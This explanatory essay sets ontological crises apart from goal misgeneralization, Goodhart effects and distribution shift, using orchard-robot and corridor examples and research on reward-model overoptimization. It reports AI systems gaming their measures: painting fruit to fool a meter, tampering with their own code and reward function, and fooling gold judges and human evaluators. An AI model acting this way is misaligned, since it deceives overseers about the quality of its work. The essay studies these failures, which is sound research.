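# How ontological crises differ from goal misgeneralization, Goodhart effects and distribution shift

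## Four failures and the part of the agent each one touches

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things in one model of the world and the agent moves to another model that does not contain them. The name dates back at least to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontological crisis is one of several ways an artificial agent can come to act against its intended goal, meaning what its designers want it to achieve. Three others are better known. In distribution shift, the agent meets situations unlike those of its training. In a Goodhart effect, optimizing a measure breaks the link between the measure and what it stood for. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

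The four failures affect different parts of the agent, so repairing one part may not fix a problem in another. They can still look alike from outside, because in each case a system that used to behave well now does something nobody wanted.

### An agent as a model plus a goal

The differences are clearest in an agent that plans. It has a model of its world, which predicts the outcomes of each action, and a goal, which ranks those outcomes. Planning turns the two into a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation.

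Many systems come out of training as a policy with no component labelled a world model, which is a reason to doubt that this picture fits them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this doubt with a proof. The proof covers agents that receive goals of the form "reach this state, then that one", with up to n such steps, and that succeed on every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. One can estimate from such an agent's choices alone how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible sub-goals and note which it pursues, since the choice carries information about which is likelier to succeed. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate errs by at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For P = 0.5, a flawless agent (δ = 0) and goals of up to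 51 steps, this bound is 0.1.

The result does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. It also takes the list of states as given and assumes a finite, fully observed world with fixed rules. It therefore shows that a capable agent needs good probabilities, but not which vocabulary the agent should use to describe the states. That vocabulary is what matters for ontological crises, so it needs its own symbol.

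One can write an agent's model as a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the agent's ontology, the set of features it uses to describe things. E is the set of environments the model covers, meaning the combinations of feature values for which it is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution over some features given others. The goal is a function R, defined on top of the model, that assigns a number to every state F can describe.

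For example, the features F of a hypothetical fruit-picking robot are colour, shape, position and ripeness. E consists of orchard rows in clear daylight. Under Q, a red object on a branch is almost certainly ripe. The intended goal R is the number of ripe fruits in the basket at the end of the day.

### One robot, four ways to fail

One morning fog fills the orchard. The camera returns grey blurs, and the robot leaves ripe fruit hanging. This is distribution shift. The vocabulary F is unchanged and R still counts ripe fruit, but the frequency of each situation has changed, and some situations now lie outside E. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how engineers detect such changes. It lists more fog than the designers anticipated among the causes, along with faulty sensors, biased sampling and use outside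 the intended domain. Fog produces what the review calls covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, does not.

The other forms of shift that Hodge and colleagues describe come closer to a change of vocabulary. In label shift, p(y) changes while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, and their example is the addition of a new class. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their labels change, because new knowledge has altered what a label means. A new class enlarges F, so it is cleaner to keep "distribution shift" for cases in which F stays the same and to call an enlarged or replaced F a vocabulary change. If the robot learns that fog is common in October and adjusts Q, its vocabulary stays the same.

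Now suppose that the designers cannot easily check ripeness, so they reward the robot according to a meter that reads the redness of the basket. The robot finds that red paint raises the reading faster than picking does. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. In their formal picture, the goal and the proxy both assign numbers to the same set of states. The orchard fits this picture because the robot's model can describe a painted fruit (red, round, unripe), to which the proxy gives a high score and R gives zero. The paint is an instance of metric manipulation, one of several mechanisms they distinguish, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else alone.

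The meter was a flawed measure from the start, but the flaw did little harm while the robot only picked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for the underlying cause, the use of an imperfect proxy in place of the intended goal. The Goodhart effect occurs once something optimizes the proxy hard enough. The same report cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

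Goal misgeneralization can occur without the meter. Suppose the designers inspect every item by hand and reward the robot only for ripe fruit, but in the training orchards all the ripe fruit is red and nothing else is. When the robot later works in an orchard where children have left red balls in the grass, it collects the balls as skilfully as it picked fruit. It has learned R′, the number of red things in the basket, instead of the intended R. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes this pattern, in which an agent behaves capably in a new setting but appears to optimize some R′ other than R.

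The feedback in this version was correct throughout, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that criterion to distinguish the failure from a bad specification. The paper also excludes failures of capability. A robot that drives into a tree has lost a capability, and its goal is not the cause. Competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than breaking down, since a stalled robot leaves the basket empty while one that collects balls fills it with rubbish.

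An ontological crisis can occur even if nothing in the orchard has changed. Suppose the robot adopts a new model of fruit that predicts taste and shelf life better than the old one did. The new model's features, F*, are sugar concentration, acidity and the gases that the skin gives off. R depends on the number of ripe fruits, but F* has no feature for ripeness, so the robot cannot rank its plans until something connects R to F*.

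The robot could connect ripeness to its new model by counting a fruit as ripe above a certain sugar level, or above a certain output of gas. The two rules might agree on fresh autumn fruit but not on fruit from cold storage. R is defined only in terms of ripeness, so it gives no reason to prefer either rule. A change of vocabulary does not always cause this problem. If the new model had kept ripeness and added sugar, R would have carried over unchanged.

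A designer could also avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. In the orchard, the robot's goal would again depend on the redness meter.

R′ in the ball case also differs from R in the crisis in what it requires inside the agent. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a misgeneralized goal is one we attribute to an agent based on its behaviour. The robot in the new orchard acts as a good collector of red things would, but nothing inside it has to represent "collect red things". An ontological crisis requires a goal that actually refers to entries in the agent's vocabulary. An agent with a hand-written utility function plainly has such a goal,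 but we would have to show that a trained network does.

### Why one incident can involve several

The four failures are different kinds of thing, so deciding whether one occurred in the fog, ball or paint example doesn't settle whether the others did. Distribution shift is a condition the agent is in. A Goodhart effect is a result of selection. Goal misgeneralization concerns what the agent learned, and an ontological crisis concerns whether its goal has a value at all.

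The ball case already combines goal misgeneralization and distribution shift. The robot had learned R′ before it left the training orchard, but only the shift revealed it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this combination by holding the true goal and the proxy goal fixed and changing only the mix of situations. A situation is "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy performs badly on the true goal. The dangerous kind of shift is from a training mix where such situations are rare to a deployment mix where they are common.

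Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of training situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the tolerance of training, some policy that pursues the proxy in deployment also counts as good enough in training. For the fruit-picking robot, suppose that red balls lie in one training row in a thousand, that each row is scored from 0 to 1, and that training stops once the robot's average score is within 0.001 of the best possible. A robot that gathers everything red loses nothing on the 999 ordinary rows and at most 1 on the remaining row, so its average is close enough to the best for training to stop. Whether training produces such a policy depends on which policies are easy for the learning method to learn.

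An agent's own actions can also cause the shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where apples earned a point, colliding with a monster lost one, and a shield would destroy the monster that ran into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples did well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed the monsters early on, then kept gathering shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. Selecting on a proxy can have a similar effect. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, pressure on the proxy pushes the system into states where the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. They liken this to prediction outside the sample, which is the problem of distribution shift.

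*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed specification and a misgeneralized goal may also occur in the same scenario, though either is enough to cause trouble. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example in which AI systems were trained where they could get away with minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward function.

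The Google DeepMind document lists two sources of misalignment: a specification that is incorrect, and one that is underspecified, so that several goals fit the training data but differ elsewhere. The ontological crisis fits the second category poorly, even though "ripe" can also be extended to sugar and gas in several ways. In the ball case, R and R′ are both defined in the new orchard but their values differ, whereas in the crisis R is undefined on the new features and nobody has chosen among its possible replacements. More examples labelled "ripe" could help with that choice, but only if somebody can still apply the word.

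### Three questions for every case

In any incident, we can distinguish these failures by asking what changed, what caused the change, and whether the intended goal still has a definite value in the vocabulary the agent now uses. The answers for the fruit robot are as follows.

| What the robot does | What changed | What caused the change | Does "number of ripe fruits" still have a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
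| Leaves fruit hanging in fog | The frequency and range of situations | The weather | Yes |
| Paints fruit red | The relation between meter reading and ripeness | The robot's own optimization of the reading | Yes; paint adds nothing to it |
| Collects red balls | The orchard, where red no longer implies ripe | The children, although R′ dates from training | Yes; balls count for zero |
| Cannot rank its plans | F, which gave way to F* | The move to a better model | Not until something links "ripe" to F* |

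The column on causes often lists more than one cause, as it does for the balls, which is useful because each cause suggests a different fix. A designer who blames the children will fence the orchard, while one who blames R′ will put balls into the training rows.

The last column needs a qualification. The grower still uses the old concepts and can bite into a fruit and judge it ripe. The intended goal therefore still exists in the grower's mind, though not in the robot, and the remaining problem is to translate between two parties who describe the same orchard with different concepts. This is called an ontology mismatch. The problem gets harder if the robot, which now describes fruit in terms of sugar and gas, breeds one that is sweet from the first week and never softens, because the grower may not know whether to call it ripe either.

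## An agent learns that its corridor is longer than it believed

The fruit robot's old and new models are not fully specified, so nobody can compute how it should carry "ripe" over from one to the other. De Blanc tests a general procedure for moving a goal from an old ontology to a new one on a case small enough to compute, a corridor of a few squares. Nothing else goes wrong in the corridor, so the example isolates the effect of a vocabulary change.

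### A temperature goal without atoms

De Blanc motivates the procedure with a larger example. An agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to define in classical terms because temperature depends on how atoms move, and the agent's model represents atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. In the quantum picture, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and the new model may not represent them at all. The agent can no longer evaluate its goal, because the goal was a function of the movement of atoms.

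Physicists kept the word "temperature" when they went through the same change, so a translation exists, but they had to choose between two descriptions of temperature. In a classical gas, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. It is also the quantity that two bodies share when no heat flows between them. These descriptions always agree in classical physics but not in quantum physics, because the atoms in a crystal keep some motion even at absolute zero. An agent that carried over the first description would rate the coldest possible crystal as slightly above zero, while one that carried over the second would rate it at zero. Designers who wrote the agent's goal in classical terms would have had no reason to specify which description they meant.

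Designers could avoid this problem by permanently fixing the agent's ontology, but de Blanc thinks such an agent would not be very powerful. A programmer who assigns utilities to states by hand has to understand those states. The programmer is likely to understand them if they designed the ontology, and much less likely to if the agent learned it from experience. De Blanc therefore starts from an ontology O₀ that the programmer understands, with a utility function U defined on it, and looks for a systematic way to translate U to a better ontology O₁.

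### Two models of one corridor

The agent at first believes that its corridor is a row of four squares. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. It could discover this by walking right from the left end, because the sensor would show the right end after four moves instead of the three its model predicts.

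De Blanc describes both corridors as finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of states, here the squares, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Chance may affect both the move and the reading.

Matrices hold these probabilities. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent starts in state j. The model also has a single output matrix A, whose column j gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in state j. In the four-square model, for instance, the second column of the matrix for "right" has a 1 in the third row and zeros elsewhere, because a step right from the second square always leads to the third.

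The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones because U is defined only on old states. To evaluate a new square, the agent finds its counterpart in the old corridor and looks up the utility there. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U. The map is also stochastic, so it can send one new square to several old ones with different probabilities. U∘φ is then the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

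De Blanc sets three conditions on φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. De Blanc expects the last case to be the relevant one, because two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other. This expectation is more plausible for corridors of four and five squares than for classical and quantum physics.

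### How the search scores a map

To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, de Blanc introduces a second map from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly. With both maps, either model can simulate the other, which is the idea behind bisimulation in computer science. For example, to simulate a step right from a new square, one can translate the square into old terms with φ, apply the old model's matrix for "right", and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to the new model's direct prediction.

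"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. If P puts all its probability on one of two outcomes and Q splits evenly between them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. With the roles reversed, it is infinite, because the approximation gives zero probability to an outcome that happens half the time.

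De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a distribution and adds up the divergences of the columns. The search looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms measure how well the old model predicts the new model's moves and sensor readings, and the last two do the same in the other direction. (The output terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description. The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in each of them, and the matrix sizes then do not match.)

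Both corridors are deterministic, so every true column has a single 1. The divergence of a column reduces to −ln q, where q is the probability that the translated model gives to the correct outcome.

De Blanc minimized the sum by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The best φ from ten runs was this one:

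| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old and new corridors correspond, as do the squares beside them, and the new middle square is divided almost equally between the two old inner squares. De Blanc observes that going from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true at the ends, but a round trip from the new middle square returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, lower than the probability of finishing on the second square (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

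### A goal that carries over and one that does not

De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 on the old fourth square and 0 elsewhere. Applying φ gives the new fifth square a utility of 1 and the rest 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc also mentions another possible answer that "stretches plausibility a bit". The agent might stand on the fourth square from the left, one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

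The sensor makes this goal easy to translate because only one square in each corridor produces the right-end reading. A φ that gave the new right end no chance of corresponding to the old one would predict that reading with probability zero, and the divergence would be infinite.

The inner squares all produce the same reading, so a goal that refers to one of them has less to hold on to. The same φ also translates goals that de Blanc did not try:

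| Goal in the old corridor | Utilities of the four old squares | Utilities of the five new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the third square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

An agent with the goal "stand in the third square" will now walk to the fourth. The old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the third square is still two steps from the left end, but the fourth is now the one that is one step from the right end. The agent's choice would satisfy a designer who had wanted it one step from the right end, but would annoy one who had counted from the left. φ is designed not to depend on the names of states, so the word "third" doesn't affect which square the agent chooses.

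The 0.496 comes mostly from the way the search penalizes errors, rather than from a measured degree of similarity. Let p be the probability that φ sends the new middle square to the old second square, and 1 − p the probability that φ sends it to the old third. In the new corridor, a step left from the middle leads to the second square. The old model can reproduce this only if φ sends the middle to the old third square, since a step left from the old second square already reaches the end. The correct outcome therefore has probability 0.715(1 − p), where 0.715 is the chance that φ⁻¹ takes the old second square to the new second square. By the same reasoning, the correct outcome of a step right has probability 0.715p. Together these two columns add −ln p − ln(1 − p) plus a constant to the penalty, which is smallest at p = ½ and infinite at 0 and 1.

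With this φ⁻¹, the search could not have matched the middle square entirely to either old square, no matter how the designers had used the word "third". A measure with capped penalties would at least allow such a match. If φ sent the middle square entirely to the old third square, the utilities would be 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the agent could stop in either place. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why the paper uses Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, given that it is not symmetrical. Another thought that choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

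The intermediate value can also affect what the agent does. Suppose it has to choose between staying in the middle square and a coin toss that puts it in the fourth square or at the left end. The translated utilities of these options are 0.496 and 0.5, so the agent is almost indifferent. Translating the goal "get as far right as possible" keeps the squares in the right order, but the steps in utility between them, which were equal, become 1, about ½, about ½ and 1. The uneven steps don't matter to an agent that can simply walk to the end, but they could matter to one that takes gambles. A designer who wanted equal steps would have to specify that separately, because the old utility function assigns values only to the old squares.

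### Why this is a separate failure

The corridor always had five squares, but learning expanded the agent's list of states from four to five. The new matrices describe the corridor perfectly. "Stand at the right end" still has a definite value under any map consistent with the sensor, but "Stand in the third square" has no definite value until somebody decides what to count from.

This case involves no Goodhart effect, because the designers wrote down the goal they meant, not a proxy that the agent could exploit. It involves no goal misgeneralization, because the agent did not infer its goal from examples, and no distribution shift, because the agent never left its training environment. Further exploration would not help, since the agent has nothing left to learn about the corridor.

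The designers' goal was clear when they wrote it, because they assigned a utility to every state in the model. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" referred to the same square, and a list of utilities for four squares has no place to record which description mattered. The goal became ambiguous only when the model gained a fifth square. This change was relatively mild, an instance of what Stuart Armstrong calls model refinement, in which the new model covers everything the old one did and improves on it.

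### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents the paper as a starting point for work on ontological crises. The method applies only to finite state models and becomes impractical when they are large. The corridor needs only two maps with 20 entries each, but a model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. De Blanc leaves it to others to find efficient maps between large, structured ontologies, and to handle continuous models and models whose time steps differ in length.

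The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. This matters because the formula uses the sensor readings to match each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one. If the agent got a new camera with different readings, the output matrices would have different rows and the formula could not compare them. The agent's motors could still rule out a map that swapped left and right. But if the motors changed too, the corridor's structure alone would not show which end was which, because the corridor is symmetric.

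People also revise their picture of the world while keeping most of their values, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it. An agent that is supposed to maximize human values may need to know how humans reinterpret those values. People do not always make this change smoothly. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that old motivations no longer make sense, and has to rebuild their preferences around the new view.

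### Agents that never give up their old terms

One objection is that a consistently designed agent would never have an ontological crisis. Suppose the designers define the agent's prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence) over the same states as its utility function. Then every hypothesis the agent can consider is about those states. Surprising evidence may confuse the agent, or the agent may explain it in the old terms. Either way, the utility function still applies because the agent's ontology hasn't changed.

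Suppose the agent can consider only corridors of four squares, but its prior allows for squares that take more than one step to cross. After walking up and down for a while, it concludes that the third square takes two steps to cross in either direction. This explains every reading it will ever get. Its "third square" now covers both the third and fourth squares of the real corridor. If its goal is to stand in the third square and it starts from the left, it will stop at the real third square and count the goal as achieved. If the designers wanted it one step from the right end, it has stopped one square short.

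The evidence fits a second explanation just as well, in which the old second square is the slow one. "The third square" would then mean only the real fourth square, and the agent would keep walking. So the agent's behaviour depends on which explanation its prior favours, and the designers probably chose that prior without the goal in mind.

The objection is correct about agents of this kind, but that does not make them safer. Someone might notice that the fruit robot could not rank its plans. The agent with the slow square ranks its plans without difficulty, predicts accurately, and still has the utility function its designers wrote. Only the connection between that function and the world has changed. The crisis has become a specification error that nobody made when writing the function and that causes no visible fault. A related point on LessWrong is that when an agent does change its ontology,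 the change may go undetected until it leads to something bad.

De Blanc's own plan for practical use partly supports the objection. The agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmer would write a utility function for one of them, and an automatic procedure would translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would always have a complete utility function, so it would never have to work out what its goal meant. Somebody would still have to decide how the third square translates, but they could do so in advance and inspect the result.

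De Blanc also considers dropping the distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A single model could then contain all nine squares, four from the short corridor and five from the long one. Utilities would be given only for the first four, and the agent would have to extend them to the other five. This makes the problem look more like goal misgeneralization, where a system also has to extend a goal from the cases it was given to new ones. But in the corridor, there is no correct answer for the agent to miss until the designers choose one.

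### Goals written in sensor readings

As in the orchard, designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of percepts, the agent's sensor readings. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, which always tries to maximize the values that arrive through its reward channel. Humans and other animals rely only partly on similar reinforcement learning.

The goal "get the right-end reading" would not change when the agent discovered the fifth square. A goal of reaching the third square is harder to specify, because that square gives the same reading as its neighbour, so the designers would have to describe a sequence. "Two moves right after a left-end reading" leads to the third square of the longer corridor, while "one move left after a right-end reading" leads to the fourth. Both stay well defined whatever the agent learns, but only because the designers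 had to choose between them when they wrote the goal. They could have chosen wrongly without knowing it, because both sequences led to the same square in the corridor they believed in.

De Blanc objects to percept goals because a reward signal is only a proxy, and also because the signal comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system. An agent that wants the right-end reading can walk to the right end, or it can hang a picture of the right-hand wall in front of its sensor. Percept goals avoid the ontological crisis but risk a Goodhart effect.

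De Blanc's method still has this problem to some extent, because it matches states by their sensor readings. Suppose the agent's new model has a sixth location, an alcove where a poster of the right-hand wall fills the sensor's view. The old model has no state for a fake wall, and only one of its squares produces the right-end reading. The output term for the alcove is −ln of the probability that φ maps it to that square, so a φ that gave this match zero probability would have an infinitely bad score. The alcove therefore gets at least some of the right end's utility, even though its wall is only a poster.

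## A reward model is optimized too hard

An agent wandering the corridor at random would seldom stop in front of the poster, but one searching for the right-end reading may stop there every time, because a picture of the wall ends the search just as the wall would. This kind of search can produce a Goodhart effect even if the agent's vocabulary never changes.

Researchers have measured the effect most closely in language models. Many of these are trained with a reward model, a learned function that scores answers in place of a human judge. Training selects for high scores, which are a proxy for good answers.

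### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In Manheim and Garrabrant's description, a regulator sees only the proxy M and selects the states where M is above a threshold. Their four types of Goodhart effect differ in why M diverges from the goal G under this selection.

The regressional type needs only noise, and its model is M = G + noise. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and both standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that some state has a proxy score of 4. The expected value of the goal is then

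E[G | M = 4] = 4 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The answer also follows from symmetry, because the goal and the noise have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the 4 on average. Only about one state in 430 scores 4 or more. If the regulator could sort the states by G itself, every state in the top 430th would have a goal value above 2.83. Noise therefore makes selection less effective, but in this model it never makes selection harmful, and a score of 6 still predicts a goal value of 3.

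In the extremal type, the proxy works for ordinary states and fails for extreme ones. One cause is that the proxy M simplifies its true relation to the goal G, so that M = G + G′, where the error G′ is small in the states people have observed. For example, suppose the quality of an answer is L − L²/10, where L is its length in hundreds of words. A designer who has seen only answers of up to 100 words uses L as the proxy, which is off by at most 0.1 on those answers. But quality peaks at 2.5 for a 500-word answer, and a 1,000-word answer has a proxy score of 10 and a quality of 0. The other cause is a change of regime, where G = M + x up to some value of M and G = M + y beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.

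The causal type occurs when someone intervenes in the system instead of choosing among its states. The robot that painted the fruit intervened by setting the meter reading directly. Intervening on a shared cause can also break the relation. Two school tests may both depend on a pupil's general skill at taking tests, so one score predicts the other. If a teacher trains every pupil to the same high level of this skill, both scores go up, but only the remaining errors now vary, so one score no longer predicts the other.

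The adversarial type involves a second agent with its own goals. In one model, the regulator selects on G_R + X, where X is an error with mean zero. The second agent knows this and selects on G_A × X, where G_A is its own goal. Over all states, that product is uncorrelated with G_A, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the regulator's selection favours states with a high X, and among those a high product usually goes with a high G_A, so the regulator's selection helps the agent achieve its goal. A more familiar example is the perhaps apocryphal story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

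### A large model in the place of people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then changes a language model so that its answers score higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go before the answers get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

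They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, the quantity de Blanc used to compare corridors. Their distance is the square root:

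d = √KL(π ‖ π_init).

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4.

The gold score first rose with distance and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimization and β how quickly it wears off. Optimization should stop where the gold score peaks, which is found by setting the slope to zero. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

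Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before it did harm. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

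The shape of the curve is evidence about the type of failure. If the proxy's only fault were noise like that in the worked example, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type. They did not expect the adversarial type because they thought their models were too weak to produce it.

The gold model is also a stand-in. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but real labels can be wrong too, because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right.

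### Whether the gold score has to fall

An imperfect proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer one point too high still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would using the true reward. A proxy's errors matter when they are larger for the answers that optimization favours.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that if the true reward is bounded, its average changes direction at most once as n grows. The average can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it establishes only that the curve has one of these four shapes. A designer still needs some true scores to find out which shape applies and where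 any turn occurs.

The amount of human feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward of roughly

σ √(2 min{K, ln(pC)}).

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, C is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and ln(pC) sets the ceiling, so K should grow only with the logarithm of C. More data raises the ceiling slowly, since √(ln C) grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range tested.

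Their experiment repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gold score followed √(ln C) with an R² of 0.992, although ln C fitted nearly as well, at 0.990. The theorem is better at explaining why gains run out than why the gold score falls. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, which trained reward models are not, and optimizing such a proxy too hard would only make the gold score level off.

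### How large the effect is in current training

In much current training, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

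Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and counted the share that three stronger judges all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

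A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubric is also a proxy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise.

Other results are more reassuring. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of judges. Models trained with an inexpensive judge scored on average within about one point of those trained with the best, at 1.2% of the grading cost of the reference judges. A judge's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict how well the model it trained would score. One judge agreed with them more than another did, but its model scored 0.37 and the other's scored 0.46. Very weak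 judges did harm performance, and one left the smallest model well below its untrained level.

These findings are compatible with the declines above. Plesner and colleagues compared finished models across judges, whereas Yang and colleagues followed a single run past its peak. A model can compare well with other finished models and still be worse than it was earlier in its own training. The weak link between agreement and outcome also fits the example of the constant error. Tests on a fixed set of answers count a judge's mistakes, but they do not show which mistakes the model will learn to exploit during training.

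The gold judge can also fail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the gold score followed the familiar rise and fall when models were trained with judges that scored outputs without reasoning first. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose very high because the trained models had learned to write outputs that fooled the gold judge as well. One small model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger model this way. This is close to the adversarial type missing from the 2022 experiments. A rising gold score is therefore evidence of real improvement only if the gold judge is hard to fool.

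The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

### A penalty for moving away from the start

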